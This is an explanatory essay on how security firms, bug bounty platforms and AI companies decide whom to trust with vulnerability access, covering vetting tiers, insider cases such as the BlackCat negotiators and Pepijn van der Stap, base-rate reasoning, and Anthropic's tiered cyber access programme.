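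Researchers from 14 countries and territories can't join Clear because criminal record checks are illegal there. One of these is Israel, which has many skilled vulnerability researchers, so a client who insists on the check excludes some good researchers for reasons unrelated to their behaviour.

Skill tests vary. SpecterOps (2025), a US firm that employs people to simulate attackers, sets applicants a scripting challenge, which it may waive for senior candidates with a lot of published code. Interviews on camera and on technical subjects follow. HackerOne relies on results instead. To qualify for Clear, Mara needs $15,000 in lifetime bounties and minimum scores of 4 for Signal, which measures the average quality of her reports, and 15 for Impact, which measures their importance. (HackerOne's newer identity page gives the Signal minimum as 44, but the scale stops at 7, so this must be a misprint.)

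The $15,000 requirement is probably the hardest to fake. Synack says it paid $600 to $900 for an average vulnerability in 2020. At that rate, Mara would need 17 to 25 accepted findings. By then the platform would have seen a lot of her work, but only what she chose to report.

Some companies then ask for references. Bugcrowd asks penetration testers for personal references and verifies the employment history of people on its *red teams*, groups that imitate a real attacker's whole operation. Synack lets up to 20 trusted members a year refer applicants, who then skip its résumé review, according to its page on referrals. A former colleague may know things about Mara that aren't in any database. But people also vouch for their friends, and a dishonest insider could refer an accomplice.

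Mara then signs a contract. HackerOne's *Clear Rules of Engagement* forbid her to reveal a flaw, or even a client's name, without the client's written approval. This gives the platform grounds to punish a leak but doesn't help it discover one. It also leaves her with less leverage if the client never fixes the flaw, because she can't threaten to publish it as she could under coordinated disclosure.

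Mara's first assignments should be ones where she can do little damage. Bugcrowd starts researchers on public programmes and lets them into private and then restricted ones as their record grows. New penetration testers also serve a probationary period. This produces evidence of how she behaves on clients' systems, which is more relevant than a clean police record, although a patient thief can still behave well until the access is worth abusing.

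Relying on a track record can also shut newcomers out. The volunteers behind Node.js, software that runs many websites, were getting more poor reports than they could handle. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) explains that they began requiring a HackerOne Signal score of at least 1.0. Since February 2026, researchers with no score have had to contact the team through a chat service instead.

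Synack sends all testing traffic through its own network, records every packet and can stop a test at the push of a button, according to its *Building Trust with a Vetted Team of Security Researchers*. Bugcrowd offers clients a gateway that can cut off one tester without disturbing the others, and its red teams need approval for their attacks. HackerOne requires Clear researchers to label their traffic or use its gateway if the client's policy requires it. Such records can show that Mara entered a system outside the agreed scope or downloaded patient files, but they don't cover what she does with a flaw afterwards.

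The last step is to remove a researcher from the platform, though the researcher keeps whatever they have learned. HackerOne promises to assume good intent and investigate before it imposes a temporary or permanent ban. Bugcrowd can close an account and also withhold payment.

### Open bounties and closed programmes

The people running an open bounty need to know much less about Mara because they mainly judge her report. The client's engineers can reproduce the flaw and check whether she stayed within the rules. A HackerOne co-founder told Canadian MPs, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that most of the targets are already exposed to the public internet, as with the Pentagon's first bounty.

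This justifies light checks on testers of a public website, but not on a tester who gets a password to the client's internal network. The closed tiers are most useful for that kind of access. Bugcrowd's *Trust Engineering Data Sheet* (2023) describes an Elite status for hackers with rare skills and exceptional professionalism, who may be invited to take a confidential background check. Synack puts every applicant through a résumé review, a technical assessment, identity and background checks, a behavioural interview and training.

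| Programme | Before Mara can take part | The companies' own criteria or figures | Control during testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid disclosure programme on HackerOne or Bugcrowd | No identity check | Open to the public | The programme's rules |
| Open paid bounty on either platform | Identity check | Bugcrowd bans accounts with 10 or more invalid reports | The programme's rules and limits on reports |
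| HackerOne Clear | Identity and criminal record checks | Signal 4, Impact 15, $15,000 in bounties | Labelled traffic or a gateway, if the client requires it |
| Bugcrowd Elite | Invitation and background check | Rare skill and exceptional professionalism | A gateway, if the client wants one |
| Synack | Five-step vetting | Historically, fewer than 10% of applicants accepted | All traffic recorded |

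Synack doesn't break down its acceptance rate by reason for rejection, so the rate may be less reassuring than it sounds. If most rejected applicants failed the technical assessment, the rate mainly shows that Synack's testers are skilled.

Synack refuses to run public programmes that pay bounties because it says they may encourage unethical hacking or provide cover for it. For example, an intruder caught halfway through an attack can claim to be a bounty hunter who hasn't written the report yet. That excuse is much weaker if all authorised testing comes from one known network. Synack has a commercial interest in this argument, since it sells the closed alternative.

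Neither open nor closed bug bounty programmes can tell whether a researcher who reported a flaw also sold it to a broker, but the people running a closed programme at least know whom to question if the flaw turns up elsewhere.

### What CREST accreditation certifies

Clients who hire a penetration testing firm often look for accreditation from CREST, a non-profit body founded in Britain in 2006. CREST accredits firms and examines individual testers, and buyers can easily confuse the two credentials.

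CREST accredits a firm after assessing how the firm runs tests, protects clients' data, and screens and trains its staff. Accreditation is evidence that the firm has reasonable procedures. It doesn't mean that every tester there has passed a CREST exam, or that CREST itself has checked anyone's background.

The individual certificates are mainly evidence of skill. Candidates answer questions and, at the higher levels, attack a practice network. The certificates expire after three years. They are reliable evidence only if the exam contents stay secret. In August 2020 someone posted to GitHub what appeared to be a large security testing firm's notes on the exams, and CREST opened an investigation.

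CREST also has codes of conduct and a complaints process that clients can use if a tester misbehaves. A client who needs background checks should ask the firm which ones it ran on the specific testers it is sending. Britain's NCSC requires security clearances for testers in its own scheme for government systems.

### Microsoft's early warnings to other companies

Security companies also have to decide which other companies to trust with information about a flaw. Microsoft releases most of its patches on one Tuesday each month. Through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), it tells selected security vendors about the flaws in advance so that their products can block attacks sooner. Microsoft says partners receive technical details and occasionally proof-of-concept tools, and send back data on what they detect. It chooses members at its sole discretion.

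The contract forbids partners to take part in attacks, and Microsoft says it suspends or removes those that break it, according to a Bloomberg report on the programme carried by Claims Journal (2025). But a partner's staff may see the details of a flaw before customers can patch it, and Microsoft can't investigate every employee. In 2012 Microsoft accused a Chinese member of breaking a confidentiality agreement and exposing a major Windows flaw. It suspected at least two other Chinese members of leaking information about the Exchange flaws that attackers used in 2021.

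Suspicion of a MAPP leak returned in July 2025, when hackers broke into more than 400 organisations through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, including the US agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Microsoft blamed state-sponsored Chinese groups. A researcher had demonstrated the main flaw at a hacking contest in May and reported it for a $100,000 prize. Attackers began probing servers on 7 July, hours after some MAPP partners had received the details, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Probes MAPP Leak After Chinese Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws*. Microsoft released the public patch the next day.

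The timing makes a leak plausible but doesn't prove one. Other hackers had known since May that SharePoint could be hacked, so they had seven weeks to look for the flaw themselves. Microsoft investigated and said only that it had "multiple working theories on the cause".

It restricted the programme anyway. Partners in countries, including China, that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government no longer get proof-of-concept code. They get a general written description instead, and only when the patch comes out. At least a dozen Chinese companies belonged to the programme, and they had previously received information at least 24 hours before the public.

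China's reporting rule allows two days, so a partner with 24 hours' notice could have waited until the patch was public and still complied. The restriction makes more sense as a response to informal pressure. A consultant at the security firm SentinelOne, who welcomed the change, said Chinese members clearly have to respond to incentives from their government. A contract with Microsoft cannot remove that pressure, but holding back the code until the patch is out limits what an affected partner can leak, whether it is dishonest, under orders or careless. Customers of the affected companies may get protection later as a result. Partners elsewhere keep their early access, so the restriction does not prevent leaks from them.

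### The HackerOne employee who took bug reports

Bug bounty platforms check the hackers who send in reports, but the platforms' own employees can also misuse those reports. In 2022 a HackerOne employee who sorted incoming reports copied some of them and anonymously reported the same flaws to the affected companies, hoping to collect bounties. HackerOne has not named him. He had access from 4 April to 23 June and contacted seven customers, according to The Stack.

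On 22 June a HackerOne customer received a report that matched a flaw it already knew about. The customer doubted that this was an innocent bug collision, and HackerOne investigated. The company said it identified the employee and cut off his access in under 24 hours (The Hacker News, 2022). It dismissed him on 30 June.

The speed of the investigation suggests that HackerOne had useful records of who had opened which reports. But it didn't use them to detect the theft in the eleven weeks before a customer complained. HackerOne could have limited the damage by letting employees open only the reports assigned to them, and by flagging anyone who read others. It could also have automatically compared duplicate reports with its access logs. As AI makes it more common for researchers to find the same bug independently, customers' suspicions will become a less reliable way to catch this kind of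 theft.

### The ransomware responders who worked with BlackCat

A company hit by *ransomware*, software that locks files until the victim pays, often hires specialists to investigate the attack and negotiate with the attackers. In 2023, three of these specialists were working with the gang known as BlackCat or ALPHV. Ryan Goldberg managed incident response at Sygnia, and Kevin Martin and Angelo Martino were negotiators at DigitalMint.

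BlackCat rented its ransomware to outside attackers. Goldberg, Martin and Martino agreed to give its administrators 20% of any ransom, according to the Justice Department's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*. American Banker's *Ransomware victims got played by their own negotiators* reports that Goldberg broke into the networks, Martin stole the data and locked the files, and Martino handled the negotiations and laundered the money.

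The former incident responders attacked five companies, including a drone manufacturer and a doctor's office whose patient data was leaked. Only a Florida medical company paid them, and it paid about $1.3 million, according to CyberScoop's *Former incident responders sentenced to 4 years in prison*.

Martino also betrayed clients who had hired DigitalMint to negotiate for them. He told BlackCat their insurance limits and bargaining positions through a private chat channel on the gang's own platform, and the gang paid him for it. Five clients paid ransoms between April and September 2023:

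| DigitalMint client | Ransom paid |
|---|---|
| Nonprofit | $26.79 million |
| Financial services company | $25.66 million |
| Hospitality company | $16.48 million |
| Retail company | $6.1 million |
| Medical company | $213,000 |

The total was about $75.25 million, which overstates the loss Martino caused because some of these clients would have paid something anyway. The hospitality company's case shows how the leaks could raise the amount a client paid. In the official chat, which DigitalMint and the client could read, Martino pleaded poverty on the client's behalf and offered $1 million. In a private chat, he told the gang to "keep denying our offers" until he found out the most the client would pay.

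In April 2026 a federal judge sentenced Goldberg and Martin to four years each. Martino got 70 months in July, and the authorities had seized about $10 million of his assets by then, according to the Justice Department's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*.

DigitalMint says it knew nothing about the crimes, and that it fired Martino as soon as the Justice Department told it about the investigation in April 2025. It also says it had industry-standard controls, including background checks. Prosecutors did not accuse DigitalMint or Sygnia of knowing about the crimes.

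The background checks probably worked as designed. Martino had worked in security since at least 2015, including at the large government contractor Booz Allen Hamilton. He was already committing crimes when DigitalMint hired him in 2022, according to court records cited in CyberScoop's *Former DigitalMint ransomware negotiator who duped clients sentenced to 70 months*, but a records search can't find a crime that nobody has reported. DigitalMint then hired Martin after Martino's conspiracy with BlackCat had begun. No public evidence shows that Martino recommended him, but a reference from Martino would have looked respectable.

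Reading the official chat didn't help either, because Martino leaked the information elsewhere. A better control would have been to keep the insurance limit from him. The client's lawyer could have held that figure and approved one offer at a time, so that Martino had only the next offer to leak. An honest negotiator plans better with the full picture, but this control would have worked even if no one suspected Martino.

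A second negotiator might have questioned why the gang kept refusing, but he would have had to come from outside the firm, because a colleague assigned to check Martino's work could have been Martin. DigitalMint could also have compared the discounts its negotiators obtained, though five cases of very different sizes might not have shown a clear pattern.

None of these controls would have prevented the trio's own attacks, because an employer can limit how its staff use clients' secrets but has little control over what they do outside work. The five companies do not appear to have been clients of either employer, and the men used their own skills and the gang's software.

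Coveware, a competitor of DigitalMint, no longer takes a processing fee when a client pays a ransom, according to Lyngaas in *The ‘groundbreaking’ case of the cyber experts who allegedly broke bad*. This removes the firm's own reason to recommend paying, but it would not have stopped Martino, whose money came from the gang.

A recovery firm's fees matter more when the suspect is its owner. Greig (2026) reports in *DOJ charges ransomware recovery CEO for secretly paying hackers* that prosecutors charged the owner of MonsterCloud, a Florida recovery firm, with fraud in October 2026. They allege that he promised to recover files without paying ransoms, but secretly paid the attackers about $8 million and charged his clients $19 million. He has not been convicted, and he denied lying to clients when reporters questioned him in 2019. If the charges are true, no check on MonsterCloud's employees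 would have protected its clients, who would have needed an independent expert to ask how the firm had unlocked the files.

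## How much a person's past and conduct reveal

Background checks found nothing against the BlackCat responders. Other checks find something, such as an old arrest, a friend on a criminal forum or a brother in Moscow, and the vetter has to decide how much it matters. It matters to the extent that it is more common among people who will abuse their access than among people who won't. Even when it is more common among abusers, most of the people it applies to may be innocent, because innocent people far outnumber abusers.

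### Ten spies among ten thousand employees

The best-known illustration comes from *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), by a panel of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science. A polygraph records a person's breathing, pulse and sweating while an examiner asks questions. The panel imagined giving 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, a test more accurate than it thought polygraph screening was likely to be.

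If the examiners set the test to catch 8 of the 10 spies, about 1,598 of the 9,990 innocent employees also fail. Only about one in 200 of the 1,606 people under suspicion is a spy.

The same calculation is easier to extend when written as odds. Before the test, there is 1 spy for every 999 innocent people. Spies fail 80% of the time and innocent people 16% of the time, so a spy is five times as likely to fail. Multiplying the odds by five gives 5 to 999, so the odds that someone who fails is a spy are about 1 to 200.

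The agency could also leave a decoy file on its network. If half of all spies open it but only 5% of innocent employees do, a spy is ten times more likely to open it. Among those who failed the polygraph, 4 spies and about 80 innocent people would also open the file. The odds that someone with both signs against them is a spy would then be about 1 to 20, so roughly 95% of these people would be innocent.

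| Who comes under suspicion | Spies | Innocent people | Spies missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who fails the polygraph | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| Those who fail it and open the decoy file | 4 | 80 | 6 |
| Everyone who fails a polygraph set to accuse fewer people | 2 | 39 | 8 |

The last row shows the panel's own alternative, which gives about the same odds as the two signs together but misses 8 of the 10 spies.

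The multiplication works only if the two signs are independent. If an employee fails the polygraph because he is anxious about his debts, and the agency then counts the debts as a second sign, it has counted much the same thing twice.

Passing offers some reassurance, because it lowers the chance that a person is a spy from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 4,200 (two spies among the 8,394 people who pass). But it also gives the spies who pass a credential. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraphs during the nine years he sold secrets to Moscow.

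Nobody knows how many exploit developers would sell their employer's work. If the figure were 1 in 100, the odds would start at 1 to 99, and the same two signs would raise them to about 1 to 20 and then 1 to 2. A manager who has no idea of the starting figure can't tell how likely a flagged person is to sell, however good the test is. The manager can still match the response to the odds. Odds of 1 to 20 justify reading someone's access logs more closely, but not firing them.

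### What different kinds of evidence could predict

A conviction is good evidence that someone once did a particular thing. It predicts future conduct best when the offence was recent and resembles what the new job would make possible. For a penetration tester, a conviction for extorting companies is much more relevant than one for drunk driving. Conviction records also include only offenders who were caught, who are probably a small and unrepresentative group in computer crime.

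Associating with criminals is weak evidence against someone in this field because many innocent people do it. Teenagers who become security researchers often learn on the same forums and game chats as teenagers who become criminals, and analysts who track gangs keep accounts on the gangs' sites. Financial ties are stronger evidence, because an honest researcher may have talked to an extortionist but would have trouble explaining a payment from one.

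Employment history shows what someone can do and whether, as far as the employer knew, they have handled access responsibly. Reputation adds more people's opinions, but those people have usually seen the same public side of the person, so ten colleagues who admire Mara's conference talks are closer to one independent source than to ten. Peter Williams had both an excellent employment history and an excellent reputation.

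A record of disclosing flaws is better evidence than praise, because with each report the researcher gave up something valuable. But people can disagree about what counts as disclosure. NL Times (2026) reported in May that police had arrested a 35-year-old man who had exposed flaws in the systems of the Amsterdam football club Ajax through the media. He calls this responsible disclosure. Police say that he repeatedly entered the systems illegally, and that prosecutors' guidelines require a finder to report at once and only to the organisation concerned. He is a suspect, and a court may agree with him, so an employer who counted the case as either a good deed or a crime would be prejudging the dispute.

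The most direct evidence is how someone behaves when they could gain by cheating and expect to get away with it. The exploit developer who kept a flaw in Facebook's chat for his own use had faced this test. Employers can set a milder one by planting a decoy file or a fake patient record that a tester has no reason to copy. But a person who leaves a decoy alone has resisted only a small temptation, and may behave differently when a broker offers $2 million. Skilled intruders are also good at recognising traps. Decoys are therefore probably better at catching careless or curious people than at showing that anyone is honest.

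### How the risk of reoffending changes with time

Criminologists have studied how long a criminal record helps predict new offences. In *Scarlet Letters and Recidivism* (2006), Kurlychek, Brame and Bushway followed boys born in Philadelphia in 1958. At first, those arrested at 18 had a much higher risk of a new arrest than their peers. After six or seven years without one, their risk came close to that of people with no record but remained slightly higher. The same researchers repeated the study with men born in Racine, Wisconsin, in 1942, and found little or no difference after about seven years.

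Later studies showed that the period varies. In *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks* (2009), Blumstein and Nakamura used records of people first arrested in New York State in 1980 to estimate when their risk of a new arrest fell to that of the general population of the same age. For people first arrested at 18, this took 7.7 years after an arrest for robbery and 3.8 years after one for burglary. In *The Predictive Value of Criminal Background Checks* (2011), Bushway, Nieuwbeerta and Blokland used Dutch convictions and estimated about ten years for young first offenders. Older first offenders needed less time. People with long records needed more than twenty years, or never reached the level of people without convictions.

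These findings make it hard to justify a lifetime ban for one youthful conviction on predictive grounds. However, they do not transfer well to exploit developers, mainly because misconduct in that field is harder to detect.

The risk declines partly because people who keep offending tend to get arrested again, so those with no new arrest after seven years are mostly people who stopped. Suppose half of a group of former offenders have stopped. If those who continue have a 30% chance of arrest each year, and those who stopped have a 0.5% chance of arrest for something else, then only about 8% of the people with no new arrest after seven years are active offenders. If the active offenders are careful hackers with a 3% chance of arrest each year, the figure is 46%. That is close to the original 50%, so seven years without an arrest would give an employer almost no information.

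The studies also count arrests or convictions of any kind, mostly for ordinary crime, while an employer in this trade worries about one rare act. Many people grow out of fighting and burglary, but an exploit developer's skill, and the price of what he could steal, may well rise in his thirties.

### Saboteurs with arrest records

Research on insiders is more closely related to security work. *Insider Threat Study* (2005), by Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues at the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University, examined 49 cases between 1996 and 2002 in which insiders sabotaged their organisation's computers or data. About 30% of the saboteurs had been arrested before, and 18% of the saboteurs had been arrested for violent offences.

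The study had no comparison group of staff who behaved well, so its finding alone does not justify background checks. Brame and colleagues estimated in 2012 that at least 30% of Americans have been arrested by the age of 23, excluding minor traffic offences. On that comparison, an arrest record does not help predict sabotage. Technical staff probably have fewer arrests than the general population, so the checks may be somewhat more useful than this comparison implies.

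If 10% of honest technical staff had an arrest record, finding a record would triple the odds of sabotage, from 1:999 to 1:333. Finding no record would lower the odds only to about 1:1,280, because 70% of the saboteurs had no record either. Most employers rely on background checks to show that a person has no record, but this is very weak evidence that the person won't commit sabotage.

The study's other findings are more useful to a manager. Most of the saboteurs had held technical jobs, and most had first had a setback at work, such as a dismissal or a dispute with a supervisor. More than half had already left the organisation when they attacked. That suggests cutting off access promptly when someone leaves, which works whether or not the person has ever been in trouble.

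But these were mostly acts of revenge, and the victims noticed because their systems stopped working. Someone who copies an exploit leaves the original in place and has reason to stay on good terms with the company. Carnegie Mellon's later research treats theft of intellectual property as a separate pattern, in which engineers often take what they have worked on around the time they resign. This pattern is closer to exploit theft, but Williams does not fit it either, because he stayed and kept stealing for years.

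### Marcus Hutchins

On 12 May 2017 a program called WannaCry began locking files on computers around the world, including those of British hospitals. Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old malware analyst in Devon, noticed that it kept trying to contact a web address that nobody owned. He registered the address, as he often did to track malicious software, without knowing that this would stop WannaCry from spreading.

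That August the FBI arrested Hutchins in Las Vegas after a hacking conference. In April 2019 he pleaded guilty to two charges over malware he had helped create between 2012 and 2015, including Kronos, which stole people's banking passwords. In July 2019 a federal judge sentenced him to time served and a year of supervision, taking into account that he had turned away from crime before he was charged.

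Greenberg (2020) tells the longer story in *The Confessions of Marcus Hutchins, the Hacker Who Saved the Internet*, based largely on Hutchins's own account. In 2013, while still involved in writing malware, Hutchins started the blog that built his reputation as an analyst. A security company later hired him because of his public work, and a criminal record check at that point would have found nothing.

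Stopping WannaCry is poor evidence of Marcus Hutchins's honesty. It showed skill and quick thinking, but registering the web address that halted the malware took a few minutes and required no sacrifice. His roughly two years of lawful work before his arrest are better evidence, because he could have gone on selling malware and was not yet trying to impress a court. No later offence has come to light.

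### Pepijn van der Stap

Pepijn van der Stap, a Dutch hacker, did useful security work while also extorting companies. Much of what is known about his youth comes from *Umbreon Unplugged* (Dissent, 2023), an interview he gave while awaiting trial. He said police first came to his house when he was about 12, after he used hacked websites to knock someone offline, and let him off with a warning. At about 16, he did something to his school's network. The director had him write 30 to 50 pages on the school's security and then moved him up a year.

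The police sent him to Hack_Right, a Dutch scheme meant to steer young hackers towards legal work. By his account it took three days. He spent two of them at a security firm that couldn't show him anything because nobody had prepared a confidentiality agreement, so he practised on hacking puzzles. He then gave a short slide presentation about what he had done. Nobody followed up, and when he tried to reach his contact a year later, that person had left.

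He later worked as a software engineer at Hadrian, an Amsterdam security company. He also volunteered for the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), whose members scan the internet for vulnerable systems and warn the owners. When police arrested him in January 2023, the government was considering a bigger role for DIVD in fighting cybercrime, according to DutchNews.nl (2023). At his trial he admitted that he had been extorting companies and posting stolen data under the name Umbreon, according to a Krebs on Security report quoted in Slashdot's *Dutch Police Arrest 'Reformed' Hacker In Shiny Hunters Investigation* (2026).

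Roel (2026), in *ShinyHunters-leider Pepijn van der S. (24) ook verdacht van opdracht geven twee*, describes some of the offences. Van der Stap locked patient files at a care provider, which got them back after somebody paid $12,000 in bitcoin. Another company had to pay him $5,000 a month for almost two years to keep its customers' data private. In November 2023 a court sentenced him to four years in prison, with one year suspended.

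DIVD had the security firm Fox-IT look for signs that he had misused its systems. DIVD (2023) asked him about two of his actions and found his explanations reasonable, and a third action fitted an investigation he was working on. It found no evidence that made abuse of its systems or information probable. DIVD had an interest in the outcome, though it did bring in an outside firm, and a skilled intruder may leave no evidence.

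If the finding is right, van der Stap behaved well inside DIVD and very badly outside it. A glowing reference from DIVD would have been truthful and correctly predicted his conduct there, but it would have misled anyone who took it as a description of his character.

DIVD now says in its *Frequently asked questions* that it screens all volunteers and that they receive a certificate of conduct. This certificate depends on what the justice authorities have on file. Van der Stap's worst offences were not on file in 2022, although some people at DIVD knew about the school. He told Dissent that a few of them had mentioned it to him after a conference talk, perhaps to encourage him, and that he felt too ashamed to discuss it.

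### The second arrest

Van der Stap left prison in December 2025, according to *ShinyHunters suspect arrested, and is now investigated over alleged murder plots* (Cluley, 2026), or in early 2026, according to other reports. He became chief technology officer and head of offensive security at Neo Security, a small Amsterdam company. On 9 September 2026 he told Krebs on Security that he was trying to turn his life around and make amends to former victims.

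Six days later, Dutch police arrested him on suspicion of taking part in a criminal organisation. They are investigating ShinyHunters, a group that steals companies' data and demands money to keep it private. The police statement, Politie's *Verdachte aangehouden in onderzoek naar hackersgroep ShinyHunters* (2026), does not name him, but his employer has. Material on his laptop also led police to suspect him of trying to arrange two murders abroad, which they say is unconnected to ShinyHunters. On 29 September a Rotterdam court ordered him held for at least another 90 days.

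Claims Journal's *Cyber Worker Allegedly Moonlighted as ShinyHunters Hacker* (2026) noted at the end of September that the arrested cyber worker had not been tried, so the allegation was still unproven. ShinyHunters denies any link to him. Cluley quotes the group telling reporters that "that individual has no association with us". The denial is weak evidence either way, because a gang might say this to protect a member or because it is true.

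The FBI's director called the arrested man an alleged leader of the group, but the police say only that they suspect him of having a role in it. The police did not arrest him over the theft of customer data from the telecoms company Odido, one of the best-known Dutch attacks linked to the group. Other people kept carrying out attacks in the group's name after his arrest, which shows at most that the group could operate without him.

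Neo Security's chief executive, Benjamin Korper, knew about van der Stap's convictions and wanted to give him a second chance. According to KSL's *Dutch 'reformed hacker' arrested in ShinyHunters investigation, police and boss say*, Korper said he had vetted him carefully but did not say what the vetting involved. An outside firm had so far found no sign that van der Stap had acted against Neo Security or its customers.

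Korper had some encouraging evidence about van der Stap, who had confessed, served his sentence and spoken openly about his crimes. But a confession can shorten a sentence, and a public story of reform helps someone find a job, so an unreformed man would also have had good reasons to offer both. A long period without crime would have been more informative. Bushway, Nieuwbeerta and Blokland estimated that young Dutch first offenders must stay crime-free for about ten years before their risk of conviction is similar to that of people with no record, and van der Stap had been free for only about nine months. His years in prison hardly count, since he had little chance to hack anyone there.

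An employer looking at Hutchins in early 2017 and van der Stap in 2022 would have seen much the same thing: a gifted young man with no criminal conviction and a good reputation in the security world. But Hutchins had stopped committing crimes and van der Stap had not, which only the two men and their criminal contacts were in a position to know. The two cases show that both outcomes are possible, but not how common either is. Relapses are also more newsworthy than uneventful careers, so people tend to hear about more of them.

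### Whether to hire former offenders

Some employers would exclude anyone with a conviction for hacking. A penetration tester can do serious damage within hours, and the people who suffer are usually the client's patients or customers, who had no say in the hiring. If another applicant is nearly as good and has no record, the employer gains little by taking the risk. Exclusion may also deter teenagers who might otherwise see a famous intrusion as a way into a well-paid job.

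The case for excluding people with criminal records is strongest when the offence was recent, serious and relevant, and when the job involves a lot of unsupervised access. Exclusion does nothing about offenders who have never been caught, and in computer crime they probably outnumber those who have. A firm that feels safe because it has excluded everyone with a record may also watch the rest of its staff less closely.

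Exclusion gives people a reason to hide their past. Van der Stap told Dissent that he had kept quiet about Hack_Right because he didn't want it to affect where he could get a job, an explanation that is self-serving but believable.

Those who favour second chances point out that skilled people banned from legal work keep their skills but have fewer lawful ways to earn money from them. There is some evidence that jobs help. Denver, Siwach and Bushway (2017) studied people with criminal records who had applied for care jobs in New York State and found that clearing them to work reduced later arrests, mainly among men. In *Work as a Turning Point in the Life Course of Criminals* (2000), Uggen analysed an experiment that had randomly offered basic jobs to former offenders. The jobs reduced offending among those aged 27 or older but had no clear effect on younger people, the group a programme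 for hackers would mostly serve.

Neither study involved people like van der Stap, who already had a good job while he was extorting companies. He said he drifted back into crime when working from home became boring. A salary was evidently not enough to stop him, though regular contact with someone who knew his history might have been. Three days of Hack_Right barely tested that idea, so his first relapse is weak evidence of whether a serious programme would work.

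### Judging people by nationality

The fairness objection to vetting researchers by nationality is that most people acquire it at birth and can't change it by behaving well, whereas a conviction is at least for something the person did. This objection would hold even if nationality did predict conduct.

Nationality may predict a little, because some governments put pressure on citizens who live on their territory or have parents there. But agents are so rare that rejecting people by nationality would turn away mostly honest researchers. Suppose, to invent some figures, that 1 in 10,000 researchers secretly works for a hostile intelligence service, and that citizens of one country are 20 times as likely to. Then about 1 in 500 researchers from that country is an agent, and a firm that rejects them all turns away 499 honest people for each agent. The service can also recruit someone with a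 different passport, and Williams, who sold to a Russian broker, was Australian.

Suspicion based on origin also does wider harm. In 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a drive against economic espionage. It led to the prosecution of several academics, and some of the cases collapsed. The department ended the initiative in February 2022. The official responsible said he had found no evidence of bias in decisions to prosecute, but acknowledged that grouping the cases under one country's name had created a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently.

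Rules about a person's actual situation are easier to defend. China's reporting duty applies to companies that operate under Chinese law, so a client has a reason to ask where a testing firm is based and which authorities it must report to. That reason doesn't apply to a Chinese-born researcher who has lived in Toronto for twenty years. If she has close family in China, an employer can ask whether anyone has put pressure on her and agree with her on what to do if someone does. It should ask the same question of a colleague with family in any other country where officials are known to apply such pressure.

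Governments reserve some work for their own citizens, and may do so because it is difficult to investigate a childhood abroad. A rule made for that reason is not evidence that the people it excludes are disloyal.

### Access in stages

A firm can widen a former offender's access gradually, as Bugcrowd does with its researchers, instead of hiring him with full access or turning him away. He might begin with copies of systems in a laboratory, move on to clients' public websites through a gateway that records everything, and then work inside a client's network only alongside a colleague. He would get access to unfixed flaws last. The firm would set the stages in advance, tell clients about any relevant conviction, and let him challenge a decision to hold him back.

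Van der Stap's job at Neo Security was senior from the start, or nearly so. No public information shows what he could access or who supervised him, so it is unclear how much the second chance Korper gave him differed from an ordinary executive appointment.

Time spent at each stage is informative only if the firm would notice misconduct. If the firm has a 10% chance each month of catching someone who is cheating, two years without catching him cut the odds that he has been cheating all along to about a twelfth of what they were. With a 1% chance, the odds fall by only about a fifth. Someone who waits until after the last stage to steal will pass in either case, so the firm has to keep monitoring after that stage.

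Staged access protects the employer and its clients, but it would not have protected the companies that van der Stap extorted in his own time in 2021 and 2022, or prevented the crimes he is now suspected of. Monitoring a recently released offender outside work is a job for the probation service, which has legal powers that an employer lacks and should not want.

The same stages make sense for new staff without a criminal record, since most of the insiders who did serious harm in this trade had passed their checks. Using them for all new staff also means a former offender isn't the only person whose downloads someone reviews. The stages take up senior staff's time, and a firm with a dozen employees may not have a second expert to spare for every test.

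## How AI companies decide who may use their models for security work

Since 2026, AI companies have had to decide which customers get models that can find flaws and write exploits with little human help. They never meet most of their customers and often answer an application within days, whereas a security firm can widen a new tester's access over months.

### Why access became a product decision

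In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not release to the public. The company said AI could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives examples, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tools had tested five million times without catching the problem.

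Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits, and later extended the project to about 150 more organisations. These partners were fairly easy to vet, because they are well known and were mostly searching their own products.

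The same method would not work for thousands of penetration testers and bug hunters. When Anthropic expanded the project, it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough to release the model and block only the dangerous requests. Because cyber work is dual use, a filter strict enough to stop attackers also stops defenders.

Anthropic now sells a public model, Fable 5.2, and a restricted one, Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, both are the same underlying model with different safeguards. How much a customer can do with it therefore depends on who Anthropic believes the customer is.

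Anthropic's public models have safeguards that "block most cyber work", according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Anyone can still use them to review code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts, but automated classifiers can block answers to riskier requests. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Van de Meer describes being blocked during a coding session, after which an older model took over. The classifiers scan everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user has never seen can trigger a block.

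A classifier has much the same difficulty as a person looking at Mara's folder, because she and a thief might ask for the same exploit in the same words. Verification gives the company information about the customer that the request doesn't contain.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On 6 October 2026, Anthropic combined Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had given vetted security teams looser limits on its less powerful models. The combined programme is still called the Cyber Verification Program and has three tiers. Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules.

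| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development, building attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
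| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

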